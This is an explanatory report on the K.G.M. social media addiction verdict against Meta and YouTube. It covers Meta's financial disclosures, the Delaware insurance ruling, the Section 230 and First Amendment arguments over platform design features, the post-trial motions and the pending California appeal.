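If they do, the punitive half of K.G.M.'s award may not be repeated in every case. California lets a defendant tell later juries about punitive damages it has already paid for the same conduct and argue that it has been punished enough. This is a good reason to think the $13.9 billion estimate is too high for 3,300 cases like hers, even if every plaintiff won.

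### What Meta told its investors

Meta published its 2025 results on 28 January 2026, the day after the K.G.M. trial began. It warned that its US trials over young users "may ultimately result in a material loss", meaning one big enough to matter to investors. Meta's $4.2 million share of the verdict is far too small to be material at a company with $60 billion in annual profit, so the warning makes sense only for the cases as a group. Meta later disclosed that plaintiffs in some of them were seeking sums in the high tens of billions of dollars.

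Goldman told the BBC that it makes sense to play down the overall exposure "so investors don't leave". Meta acknowledged in its written disclosures that the exposure was large, but could not tell investors how much it would eventually pay.

In August, Meta told investors to expect a legal expense of about $10 billion from its settlement with the states, according to Telecompaper's *Meta expects USD 10 bln Q3 legal expense*. Its earlier cost forecast for the year had not included this expense. The final charge for the third quarter was $9.89 billion, more than 2,300 times Meta's share of the K.G.M. award. Operating income (profit before interest and tax) fell 37% to $12.99 billion. Without the charge, it would have risen about 11%.

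Under US accounting rules, a company records a legal loss once it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. Before then, it usually describes the risk without recording a loss. Thousands of untried injury claims are therefore harder to record than an agreed settlement. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta has set aside an undisclosed amount for a separate penalty in New Mexico.

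The financial press disagreed about how much the legal costs hurt Meta. *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* (Patton, 2026) played them down, while *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) emphasised the pressure that settlements and AI spending were putting on profit and cash. The charge reduced Meta's operating income that quarter by more than 40%, but it was less than a third of the $34.91 billion that Meta put into capital investment in the same period.

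Investors didn't seem to expect the remaining cases to overwhelm Meta's business. Its shares rose by as much as 7% after the October results, even though Susan Li, its finance chief, warned of further legal risks, including more trials over young users, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Revenue had beaten expectations, so we can't tell from the rise what investors thought of the lawsuits alone.

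### Whether insurers have to pay

Meta had hoped to pass some of the cost on to its liability insurers, which include units of Hartford and Chubb. On 27 February 2026, during the K.G.M. trial, Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court ruled that the insurers did not have to pay for Meta's defence in the social media suits.

The policies covered accidents, but Rennie found that the suits described deliberate acts, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026) identifies Meta's deliberate design and operation of its platforms as the basis of the ruling. Rennie applied California law, under which a deliberate act generally isn't an accident even if nobody intended the harm. The ruling is therefore consistent with Meta later losing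 the K.G.M. case for negligence.

The ruling covers only lawyers' fees and other defence costs. Insurance Business' *Meta's insurers win child harm defense battle in Delaware court* notes that the ruling leaves open whether the insurers might have to pay damages. Meta's chances of making them pay look poor, however. In California the duty to defend is broader than the duty to pay damages, so an insurer with no duty to defend will rarely have to pay damages.

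Some insurance lawyers think Rennie went too far. In *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, Malone and O'Neill (2026) call the decision potentially troubling for policyholders. Their firm, Anderson Kill, represents policyholders against insurers, so it has an interest in the outcome. Still, many companies could lose insurance coverage if a deliberate choice about a product's design is enough to rule out an accident.

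Meta asked the Delaware Supreme Court in June to review the decision. Even if it wins there, it will have to pay K.G.M.'s punitive damages itself, because California doesn't let companies insure against them.

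## Why did Section 230 and the First Amendment not stop the case?

Judge Kuhl let K.G.M.'s case go to a jury because she found that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protects a company from claims about features that keep children using its app. Both laws would have stopped K.G.M. from suing over what other people posted there. Nearly all the pending cases depend on this distinction between features and posts. If higher courts reject it, many of those cases will fail, however strong the evidence about a particular child is.

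### How the Section 230 test works

Congress passed Section 230 after two New York cases about early online services. In 1991 a federal court found that CompuServe wasn't liable for a defamatory newsletter in its electronic library, because it had little or no control over the contents. In 1995 a state court held Prodigy liable for defamatory comments on its bulletin board, because Prodigy had removed other offensive comments and so acted like an editor. Companies were therefore safer from liability if they didn't moderate, and Congress wanted to change that.

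The ruling in Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), that state's own case over Instagram, goes through this history and divides the Section 230 test into three questions:

1. Does the defendant provide or use an online service, such as a website or an app?
2. Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information?
3. Did somebody else provide that information?

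Section 230 protects a company only if it provides an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the content at issue, and someone else provided that content. All three conditions are met when a user posts a libel on Facebook and the victim sues Meta. If Meta itself misleads parents about Instagram's safety, the third condition isn't met and Section 230 doesn't protect it.

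Courts also consider the substance of a claim, not just its name. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out product liability claims against YOLO, an anonymous messaging app, because the teenagers' injuries came from other users' abusive messages.

Everybody agrees that Meta runs an online service, so most of the argument is about whether the claims treat it as a publisher. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the US Supreme Court to review a Nevada case, Meta argues that publishers decide how much to publish, in what format, for how long and to whom, and that a claim attacking any of those decisions treats it as a publisher. Meta also points out that Section 230 mentions publishers and speakers separately, and argues that if the word "speaker" already protects a company from liability for the content itself,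 "publisher" should cover something more.

The Massachusetts court thought this reading had some commonsense appeal, but it preferred the meaning of "publisher" in defamation law, the subject of both New York cases. Under that law, a claim treats someone as a publisher if it blames them both for passing information on and for its content. A claim that doesn't depend on what the posts said meets only the first condition, so Section 230 doesn't bar it.

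### The plaintiffs' way around it

The plaintiffs framed their design and failure-to-warn claims so that the answer to the second question would be no. They don't seek damages over any particular cruel or dangerous post.

The plaintiffs' best-known precedent is *Lemmon v. Snap*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2021. Snapchat had a filter that showed how fast a user was moving. The parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. The court let the parents sue because Snap could have designed a safer product without altering anything its users posted.

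But the comparison with Instagram is imperfect, because the speed filter was dangerous even if nobody posted the footage, whereas autoplay does nothing until there is a video to play. The Massachusetts court noticed this difference, described Instagram's features as publishing tools, and rested its decision on other grounds. The Nevada Supreme Court, however, adopted the reasoning of *Lemmon* in a 2025 case against TikTok, according to the National Law Review.

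The plaintiffs can cite *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) to support their failure-to-warn claims. The Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a networking website for models over its failure to warn her that men were using it to find rape victims. The company had learned about the men from an outside source, and it could have warned her without changing what users posted. Meta could similarly warn parents about infinite scroll without removing any posts.

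### What Judge Kuhl let the jury consider

Kuhl first rejected the companies' Section 230 argument in October 2023, in an 89-page ruling on the master complaint. She allowed claims over infinite scroll, tools that alter a user's appearance, and reward systems that keep users checking an app. In July 2024, after the companies asked her to strike allegations about online challenges and misconduct by other users, she ruled that Section 230 did bar claims over some types of features.

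Kuhl described the limit again in September 2025, when she allowed the plaintiffs' experts to testify. She said the plaintiffs could go ahead if they didn't try to hold a company liable "for allowing that content to exist", according to *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (Mekelburg, 2025).

The four companies then asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Kuhl refused all four in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), dated 5 November. Meta had argued that infinite scroll merely led K.G.M. to more content. Kuhl replied that a feature can itself cause harm even if it also pushes someone towards harmful content. K.G.M.'s sworn evidence about infinite scroll and autoplay, with Dr Bagot's expert opinion on autoplay, was enough for a jury to consider both features.

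Meta had also asked for separate rulings on 20 injuries, features and warnings. Google wanted rulings on four of its alleged wrongs, including its recommendations and weak age restrictions. Kuhl refused because California judges can grant summary judgment only on a whole claim, and each feature was only part of a negligence claim. That probably helps explain why the verdict form covered the design or operation of each platform in general.

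The plaintiffs hadn't based their claims on like counts (the public tally of likes on a post), so these were outside the case, along with the recommendations that the jury instructions ruled out.

In her June 2026 post-trial ruling, Kuhl said the jurors had heard repeatedly that they must not consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The companies, however, could argue that content was what had harmed K.G.M. The Daily Journal's *Judge lets social media firms keep key defenses in youth suits* (2025) reported that Kuhl had refused in October 2025 to strike their defences of immunity, free speech and shared fault.

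The jurors therefore had to separate harm caused by content from harm caused by features, which is difficult. They never had to explain how they did it, so we can't tell from the verdict whether an ordinary jury can follow the distinction.

In August 2026, Kuhl again let negligence claims over Meta's design features go ahead, according to MLex's *Meta denied judgment against claims in California social media addiction case* (2026).

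### The federal judge drew a different line

Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who handles the group of federal suits, dismissed only some of the plaintiffs' five priority claims in a November 2023 order, Courthouse News reported. For each feature, she considered whether a company could fix the alleged defect without changing how it published users' posts.

Parental controls, better age checks, an easier way to delete an account and tools that let users limit their own time all passed this test. An endless feed failed because the remedy would be to show people fewer posts. She also ruled out design claims over recommendation algorithms and default limits on how long a child could stay on an app.

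The table shows whether plaintiffs could bring a design claim over each feature.

| Feature | Kuhl | Gonzalez Rogers, 2023 | Massachusetts court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notifications | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommending other users' content | No | No | Not among the listed features |
| Appearance filters | Yes | Yes | Not among the listed features |
| Weak age checks | No separate ruling | Yes | Yes |

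The disagreement over infinite scroll matters most here because K.G.M.'s case relied heavily on that feature. Under the 2023 order, a federal plaintiff with the same history could not have argued that infinite scroll was a negligent design. She could still have argued that the companies should have warned her about it, since Gonzalez Rogers let the warning claims go ahead.

Those claims may not be secure either. In later rulings on the states' and school districts' cases, Gonzalez Rogers called Section 230 "a fairly significant limitation" on what they could claim. She was also sceptical of their failure-to-warn theories but allowed them "for now", according to the summary in the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

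She has still let much of the litigation move toward trial. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss the states' claims against Meta, writing that a court could reasonably find the company's design and rollout of specific features unfair or unconscionable (Quartz, 2026).

A state judge such as Kuhl doesn't have to follow a federal trial judge such as Gonzalez Rogers, even on a federal law like Section 230. The Massachusetts court didn't follow Gonzalez Rogers either. It said she did not appear to have considered what "publisher" meant in defamation law or why Congress passed Section 230.

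### Can design be separated from content?

Eric Goldman, a Santa Clara law professor, thinks the distinction between design and content is a mistake. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against TikTok Can Proceed in Nevada* (2025), he calls "content-neutral design features" an "obvious oxymoron". He argues that every decision about how to gather, organise or deliver content puts some of it ahead of the rest, so a design decision is an editorial one. He adds that every business, including every publisher, tries to keep its customers for as long as possible.

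Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, made a similar argument the day after the verdict. He imagined an Instagram that kept its infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications but showed only videos of paint drying. He argued that nobody would become addicted to it, so the content must be what draws people in. If every choice about presenting content counts as design, he wrote, Section 230 protects effectively nothing.

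Masnick's drying paint example shows that the features need interesting content to hook anyone, but they might still add to the harm once that content is there. Instagram could show the same posts ten at a time, with a button to load more. If some children would then put their phones down earlier, infinite scroll was contributing to their use. Under the substantial factor test, the features didn't have to be the whole cause.

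Meta told the Massachusetts court that its features couldn't make anyone addicted without other people's posts. The court accepted that the features need some content, but said this didn't settle the matter, because the state blamed the features and not anything in the posts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Litigation Shield Under Fire in Massachusetts Court*, someone at the hearing said it makes no difference on Instagram whether a post is "Thomas Paine's Common Sense or nonsense", as long as people look at it.

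Kuhl relied on *Lee v. Amazon* (2022), a California appeals court case about skin creams containing mercury that other companies sold through Amazon. Those sales depended on listings the sellers wrote, but the court ruled that this wasn't enough to protect Amazon under Section 230. If it were, Section 230 would cover nearly all of an online company's business, because almost everything the company does involves somebody else's content at some point.

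Autoplay is a good test of both arguments, and the courts' distinction works well for it. A 12-year-old watching football videos in bed, each starting as the last one ends, might fall asleep at 1 a.m. instead of 11 p.m. She would lose the same two hours if the videos were about cooking. YouTube could make her tap the screen before each new video without removing any of them.

Now suppose autoplay shows her one video after another about extreme dieting, and she develops an eating disorder. Autoplay increased the number of videos she saw, but the harm depends on what was in them. Goldman and Masnick's argument is much stronger here, because it is hard to sue over the eating disorder without objecting to the content of the videos.

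The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached a similar conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting said Facebook's algorithm helped radicalise the gunman. The court found that she couldn't show the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one type of content over another, so Section 230 barred her claim.

K.G.M. had both kinds of injury. Her lost sleep and hobbies are more like the first example. Her body dysmorphia is more like the second if it came from looking at other people's photos, but not if it came from Instagram's own beauty filters. The jury set one figure for all her harm, so nobody can tell how much of the $3 million in compensation depends on the harder kind of claim.

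Meta also defends autoplay by arguing that every platform must choose whether to show a lot of content or a little, and that Section 230 leaves this choice to the publisher. But having to choose doesn't make every option safe for children. A newspaper has to choose an ink, and its readers could still sue if the ink were poisonous. Meta could fairly object that autoplay, unlike ink, affects what people see next.

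### Why the First Amendment didn't stop the case either

The First Amendment was a separate free-speech defence, and it gets stronger if the Section 230 defence fails. When courts decide that a feature is the company's own conduct and not a user's post, Meta can reply that the feature is part of its own expression. In its petition, Meta accuses the Nevada Supreme Court of inconsistently ruling that Meta's design choices are too much its own for Section 230 to protect, but not expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect.

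Meta relies on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), which protected a newspaper's decisions about its size and content, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court said the same principles apply to social media. Meta compares autoplay to a television channel showing a marathon, and a notification to an advertisement for a new book.

Kuhl rejected this argument in January 2025 and again that November. She found that infinite scroll isn't comparable to an editor's choice of what to include, because it affects how people use the platform whatever they are looking at. *Moody* doesn't settle the point because, as Goldman acknowledges, the Supreme Court expressly left open how the First Amendment applies to some algorithms and design features.

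A Massachusetts trial judge was also unconvinced when Meta compared Instagram's design to a newspaper's front page, as Law360 reported in *Meta's Newspaper Analogy Doesn't Sway Instagram Judge*. An editor who puts a story on the front page is telling readers that it matters, but it's much harder to identify a message in autoplay.

Still, Meta has a serious argument that speech doesn't lose First Amendment protection by being "addictive". The Supreme Court recognises only a few traditional exceptions to free speech, such as obscenity. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children and refused to create a new exception for such games. The plaintiffs therefore need the courts to agree that these features aren't speech, or that ordinary negligence law can regulate them even if they are.

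The closest Ninth Circuit ruling is *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), about a California law that limits "addictive" feeds for minors. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged the law on free speech grounds. The court blocked a requirement that platforms hide like counts from minors by default, because the requirement regulated content and California had less restrictive options. The court left most of the law in place, according to Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing ‘Addictive’ Social Media Feeds*.

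Snap cited that ruling to try to avoid the K.G.M. trial. Kuhl answered that the plaintiffs objected to notifications that manipulate how long people stay, not to like counts.

### Where the appeals courts stand

The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, issued the ruling that helps plaintiffs most. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect them. The Mass Law Blog calls the decision "potentially a sea change".

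*Anderson* goes further than Kuhl, who did not let jurors hold Meta or YouTube liable for recommending content. It could also hurt plaintiffs, because a company can invoke the First Amendment to defend its recommendations if they are speech. The ruling doesn't bind California courts.

Other courts have read Section 230 more broadly. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that it covered Facebook's algorithm, which had allegedly shown Hamas posts to interested users. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court threw out claims by victims of the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting, although the victims had also called the platforms addictive. In its petition, Meta counts eight courts on its side and four on the other.

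The Massachusetts court explained most of this apparent split by saying that in every case Meta cited, except the one before Judge Gonzalez Rogers, the harm came from what somebody had posted. That explanation is convincing for the Hamas case and probably for the Buffalo case, where the gunman had seen racist material online.

The argument that Section 230 does not protect features that treat all content alike is harder to reconcile with *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). In that case, a man died after buying heroin from a dealer he had met through a website, and his mother blamed the algorithm that connected them. The algorithm treated all content alike, but the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 protected the website. Federal judges in California have to follow *Dyroff*, so the companies may do better in federal court in Oakland than they did in Boston.

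Two state supreme courts have sided with the states. Nevada's court ruled against TikTok in November 2025 and against Meta on 24 April 2026, rejecting both the Section 230 and First Amendment defences. The Massachusetts ruling of 10 April 2026 dealt only with Section 230. All three decisions came before any trial, when judges must assume the allegations are true, so they allow this kind of claim without finding that the companies did anything wrong.

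Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, says the Massachusetts court "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" Section 230 in that state. "Eliminates" seems too strong, because the court would still bar claims over defamatory, abusive or otherwise harmful posts by users, the claims Congress was worried about in 1996.

The companies had hoped the Ninth Circuit would decide whether Section 230 bars the design claims in the federal group of cases. On 10 August 2026 it dismissed their appeals without deciding that question. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and doesn't give a company the right to avoid a trial, so Meta has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. The Massachusetts court disagreed and let Meta appeal early, though Meta then lost. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, the companies may have to pay for a full trial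 before an appeals court will hear their Section 230 argument, even if that argument would win.

The US Supreme Court hasn't ruled on whether Section 230 or the First Amendment blocks social media addiction suits. In May 2026 it declined to hear Meta's appeal in a Vermont case, but that appeal was about whether Vermont's courts had authority over the company, according to Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Denies Meta’s Challenge to Vermont Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (2026).

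Meta's Nevada petition to the US Supreme Court raises both Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta has also asked the Court to review the Massachusetts decision, as MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reported in August. If the Court takes either case, its reading of Section 230 will bind every court hearing these suits, including the one that hears the K.G.M. appeal.

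## What did the judge rule after the trial, and what is now on appeal?

Judge Kuhl upheld the whole verdict on 9 June 2026. She refused to enter judgment for Meta and YouTube or to give them a new trial. Both companies appealed in July to the California Court of Appeal, which could uphold the award, reduce it, order another trial or end K.G.M.'s case.

### The two motions

Meta and YouTube made the two requests that defendants usually make to the judge after losing a jury trial in California. Meta filed its papers on 4 May, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*.

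One motion was for judgment notwithstanding the verdict, a ruling that sets aside a jury's verdict because the evidence could not legally support it. If the judge grants the motion, the defendant wins the case outright. She can't decide that a witness was unconvincing, and she must draw every reasonable inference in favour of the side that won at trial. The motion fails if there was substantial evidence for each thing the plaintiff had to prove, meaning evidence solid enough for a reasonable juror to rely on. A defendant can also win if the law bars the claim whatever the evidence shows, and the companies said Section 230 did that.

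The other motion was for a new trial. In deciding it, the judge can weigh the evidence herself, including whether she believed the witnesses. Under section 657 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, she can overturn a verdict on the evidence only if she is convinced that the jury "clearly should have reached a different verdict". She can also order a new trial because of a legal mistake, juror misconduct or excessive damages. If the damages are the only problem, she can let the plaintiff choose between a smaller award and another trial. A plaintiff who loses this motion still has a case but must try it again before a new jury.

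Dr Bagot told the jury that K.G.M. was addicted to social media, but the professionals who had treated her had never diagnosed this. In ruling on the motion for judgment, Kuhl had to accept that the jurors could believe Bagot, but on the motion for a new trial she was free to find the treating professionals more convincing. Her refusal to order a new trial means she didn't think the jury was clearly wrong, though she might still have voted differently as a juror.

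### What the companies argued and how Kuhl answered

Kuhl heard arguments on 4 June and ruled five days later in a 26-page order. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she said she had repeatedly rejected similar arguments from the companies about Section 230 and the First Amendment.

On Section 230, Meta argued that the trial evidence repeatedly tied K.G.M.'s problems to what she had looked at, not to autoplay or infinite scroll. According to Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026), Meta said that messages, likes and photos had kept her on Instagram and that the features only helped to publish them. Kuhl found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", Insurance Journal reported. She also wrote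 that K.G.M. had presented a case that her harms "flowed directly" from YouTube's design.

That answer addresses the evidence better than the law. Even if there was plenty of evidence that content hurt K.G.M., there could also be enough evidence that the features did, and the jury was then entitled to choose. But Meta also says that running a feed is part of publishing, however much harm the feed does, and the appeals court will have to decide that legal question itself.

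YouTube relied more on the First Amendment. Its lawyers said K.G.M. had "directly targeted speech" by attacking likes, notifications and curated feeds, according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). Kuhl replied that there was substantial evidence that YouTube's features could create addiction regardless of the "expression" they delivered.

Jurors were not supposed to hold recommendations or like counts against either company, and part of YouTube's complaint is that the trial covered matters that should have been excluded. During the trial, the companies' lawyers objected many times to questions they thought came too close to content. Those objections help them now because an appeals court will usually consider a complaint about the trial only if the lawyers raised it at the time. Judge Kuhl answered that she had repeatedly told the jurors not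 to consider content, and appeals courts normally assume that jurors follow such instructions.

The companies also challenged the proof of causation, saying K.G.M.'s own expert on specific causation had conceded that part of the question was "impossible" to determine, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta, Google challenge landmark addiction verdict, seek new trial* (2026). Such a concession weakens an expert but needn't defeat the claim, because the substantial factor test didn't require K.G.M. to measure each company's exact share of her harm. Kuhl found the evidence sufficient.

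*Landmark $6 Million Verdict Holds Social Media Platforms Liable* (Nunez, Harper and German, 2026) reports that both companies answered the failure-to-warn claim by saying that no warning could have changed K.G.M.'s behaviour. K.G.M.'s habit of getting round her mother's rules supports that argument, but her mother's testimony that she would have withheld the phone counts against it. In her order, Kuhl wrote that Meta "never provided adequate warnings" about the harm its features could do to minors. That shows Meta broke its duty, but K.G.M. still needs her mother's testimony to answer the argument that a warning would have made no difference.

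The last main argument concerned punitive damages. YouTube's lawyers said no evidence showed that the company believed it was harming young people and carried on regardless. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), Kuhl found substantial evidence that Meta had shown "a willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users". She also cited evidence suggesting that YouTube "prioritized its own profits over the safety concerns of its ...".

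The Center represents K.G.M. and chose which passages to quote, but the ones about YouTube are milder than the ones about Meta. A company can put profit ahead of safety concerns without believing that anyone is likely to get hurt. The Lanier Law Firm's *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict*, also from K.G.M.'s side, says Kuhl found conscious disregard by both companies. Still, YouTube seems to have a better chance than Meta of overturning its punitive damages, since the internal documents about Meta were more damaging.

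### The appeals so far

Meta's notice of appeal is dated 7 July and YouTube's is dated 13 July (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). In California, a notice of appeal only has to identify the ruling the party is challenging. The arguments come later, in written briefs, so the motions Kuhl rejected are the best guide to what the companies will argue.

Meta has said more than Google about its grounds for appeal. After the June ruling, its spokesperson said that K.G.M.'s lawyers were trying to "improperly circumvent Section 230 and the First Amendment" and that Meta expected to win on appeal. When it filed its notice of appeal, Meta repeated its claim that nobody can link teen mental health to a single app, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Google's spokesperson mentioned only "standard motions for this case to move forward",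 a remark reported in ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). K.G.M.'s lead trial lawyer, Mark Lanier, said her team expected the appeals court to affirm the verdict.

Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* points out that the companies can also challenge the rulings that let the case reach a jury. Those include Kuhl's refusal in November 2025 to end the case before trial. Eric Goldman told Bloomberg Government that he wouldn't assume an easy win for the plaintiffs, and that in one scenario "these trials get entirely vaporized". The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* predicts that the companies will also argue that the link between design and injury was too weak.

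Meta and YouTube now have a final judgment in the K.G.M. case. The Ninth Circuit requires one in the federal cases before it will consider their Section 230 defence there. The federal injury cases have produced no verdict, so the California appeals court may well be the first to review that defence with a full trial record.

The appeal process is slow. The trial court must first assemble the record, including transcripts of about eight weeks of trial. The companies then have between 40 and 70 days to file their opening briefs, depending on how they prepare the record. K.G.M. has 30 days to answer, and the companies have 20 days to reply. Extensions are common. Outside groups, such as technology trade associations or children's charities, can ask to file supporting briefs until two weeks after the last reply. Three judges then hear argument and have 90 days to decide once the case is fully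 before them.

As of early December 2026, the press does not appear to have reported any opening brief, supporting brief, hearing date or request for faster review, though some of these may be on file. Civil appeals in Los Angeles often take a year and a half or more from the notice of appeal to the decision. At that pace, the court would rule around the start of 2028, after the trials Kuhl has set for March and August 2027, so her next juries will probably hear their cases under the same legal rules as K.G.M.'s did, unless the US Supreme Court intervenes first.

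The losing side can then ask the California Supreme Court to take the case. If a question of federal law remains after that, it can ask the US Supreme Court. Both courts refuse most requests.

### How much the appeals court can reconsider

The Court of Appeal won't hold another trial or hear from K.G.M. again. It examines some rulings more closely than others, depending on the kind of question each ruling decided.

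| Question | How the Court of Appeal reviews it |
|---|---|
| Does Section 230 bar the claims? | Afresh |
| Does the First Amendment protect the features? | Afresh, probably including some of the key facts |
| Did the platforms harm K.G.M.? | The finding stands if substantial evidence supports it |
| Would a warning have made a difference? | The finding stands if substantial evidence supports it |
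| Did the companies act with malice, oppression or fraud? | The finding stands if a reasonable jury could have thought it highly probable |
| Should Kuhl have let in a piece of evidence? | Her ruling stands unless it was outside the range of reasonable choices |
| Are the punitive damages unconstitutionally high? | Afresh |

Judges who review a question afresh owe Kuhl's answer no deference. Three appeals judges could read Section 230 differently than she did and end the case, even if they agreed with the jury about everything that happened to K.G.M.

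The companies have a much harder task on causation. The appeals court will ask whether a reasonable jury could have reached this result, as Kuhl did on the motion for judgment. Kuhl could also weigh Bagot's opinion against the therapists' notes when she considered the motion for a new trial, but the appeals court can't, so K.G.M. keeps her verdict if both sides had credible evidence.

This division between law and fact is less strict in some First Amendment cases. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), the US Supreme Court required appeals judges in such cases to examine the record themselves, so that a jury can't punish protected speech by mistake. Meta and YouTube could use that rule to ask the appeals court to examine more closely whether the jurors blamed the platforms' features rather than users' posts. They would first have to persuade the court that the features count as expression.

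Appeals judges also review malice more strictly than causation. In *Conservatorship of O.B.* (2020), the California Supreme Court told them to account for the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence. California also requires proof that a company's officer, director or senior manager took part in the wrongdoing or approved it. Against Meta, K.G.M.'s lawyers can cite Mark Zuckerberg's decision to keep beauty filters after experts warned about them.

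A mistake at trial is grounds for overturning a verdict only if it probably affected the result. In *Pool v. City of Oakland* (1986), the California Supreme Court listed the closeness of the jury's vote as one factor to consider when a judge has given a wrong instruction. That could help the companies, especially on damages, where K.G.M. won with the minimum number of votes required.

### Interest and the bond

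K.G.M. can collect her money during an appeal unless the companies provide security, usually an appeal bond, which is an insurer's promise to pay if the appeal fails. In California, a bond from a licensed insurer must cover one and a half times the judgment, or $9 million for the full $6 million award. Meta's share would be $6.3 million and YouTube's $2.7 million. The two sides can also agree to do without a bond, and K.G.M.'s lawyers would have little reason to worry that either company would be unable to pay.

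Unpaid judgments of this kind earn 10% simple interest a year in California. On $6 million, that is $600,000 a year, not counting interest on any legal costs that Kuhl adds to the judgment. If the appeals take two years, the companies will owe K.G.M. another $1.2 million.

The 10 percent interest can't have much effect on these appeals. The rate is more than a company can safely earn on its cash, so in theory it discourages appeals that only delay payment, but Meta's share is $420,000 a year, which Meta earns in less than four minutes. That is very little compared with the billions that the precedent could cost the companies if they don't get it removed. K.G.M. gets reasonable compensation for the wait only if she wins.

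If the Court of Appeal reduces the award, interest on the smaller sum generally runs from the original judgment. If it orders a new trial and K.G.M. wins again, interest generally runs from the new judgment, so she would lose interest for the years in between.

### What each result would mean for the other cases

A Court of Appeal decision binds other courts only if the judges publish it. Most civil decisions go unpublished, and lawyers generally can't cite those as precedent. But a case this important would almost certainly qualify for publication. A published opinion would bind every trial court in California, including Kuhl's, unless another Court of Appeal disagreed or the California Supreme Court took up the case.

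A California appeals court's ruling would not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland on Section 230 or the First Amendment, because federal courts decide questions of federal law for themselves. She would normally follow it on California law, such as what counts as negligence, unless she had good reason to think the state's Supreme Court would disagree. But many of the federal plaintiffs come from other states and may be suing under those states' laws.

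**If the court affirms the verdict**, K.G.M. gets $6 million plus interest, and the other California plaintiffs get a secure legal basis for their design claims. Kuhl already allows those claims, so her trials would change little. But a win would be worth more in settlement talks, because an appeals court would be less likely to overturn the award.

Goldman wrote on his blog that the companies will "inevitably" have to rework their main services if they can't get broad relief on appeal (quoted in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*). He thinks those changes would hurt other groups of users who benefit from social media and weren't represented at the trial.

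In the federal cases, Gonzalez Rogers could find the opinion persuasive, but her 2023 order barring design claims over infinite scroll would stand unless she changed it, and the Ninth Circuit's *Dyroff* decision would still bind her.

**If the court reverses on Section 230 or the First Amendment**, the effect depends on how much of the case it rejects. If it decides that Section 230 protects all the features, K.G.M. would lose her negligence claim, as would nearly all plaintiffs in the California group who rely on the same features. Failure-to-warn claims might survive, since a company can give a warning without changing what it publishes.

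The jury found for K.G.M. on a separate failure-to-warn claim, so she would argue that this finding alone supports the award. The companies would answer that the jurors set one damages figure for both claims and might have awarded less for failure to warn alone. The court could accept either argument or order a new trial on damages only.

A court sympathetic to the companies is perhaps more likely to protect some features and not others. It might decide, for example, that infinite scroll is part of publishing but that Instagram's own beauty filters are not. The verdict form didn't ask which features had harmed K.G.M., so nobody could tell whether the jurors had relied on a protected one. She would probably need a new trial, and the other plaintiffs would have to rebuild their cases around the remaining features.

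A First Amendment ruling would do more lasting damage to the plaintiffs than a Section 230 ruling, because Congress can amend Section 230 but can't override the Constitution by passing a law. The First Amendment reasoning could also threaten state laws that restrict addictive feeds.

Neither kind of reversal would end the federal cases. A teenager might then be able to sue over an app feature in federal court in Oakland but not in state court in Los Angeles, until the US Supreme Court settled the disagreement.

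**If the court reverses on causation or a mistake at trial**, the decision would probably hurt other plaintiffs less. A ruling that K.G.M. hadn't proved her case would depend on her family history, her medical records and Bagot's evidence, and other plaintiffs have different histories. She would normally lose outright if the evidence was too weak, and get a new trial if the problem was a wrong jury instruction or evidence that Kuhl should have excluded.

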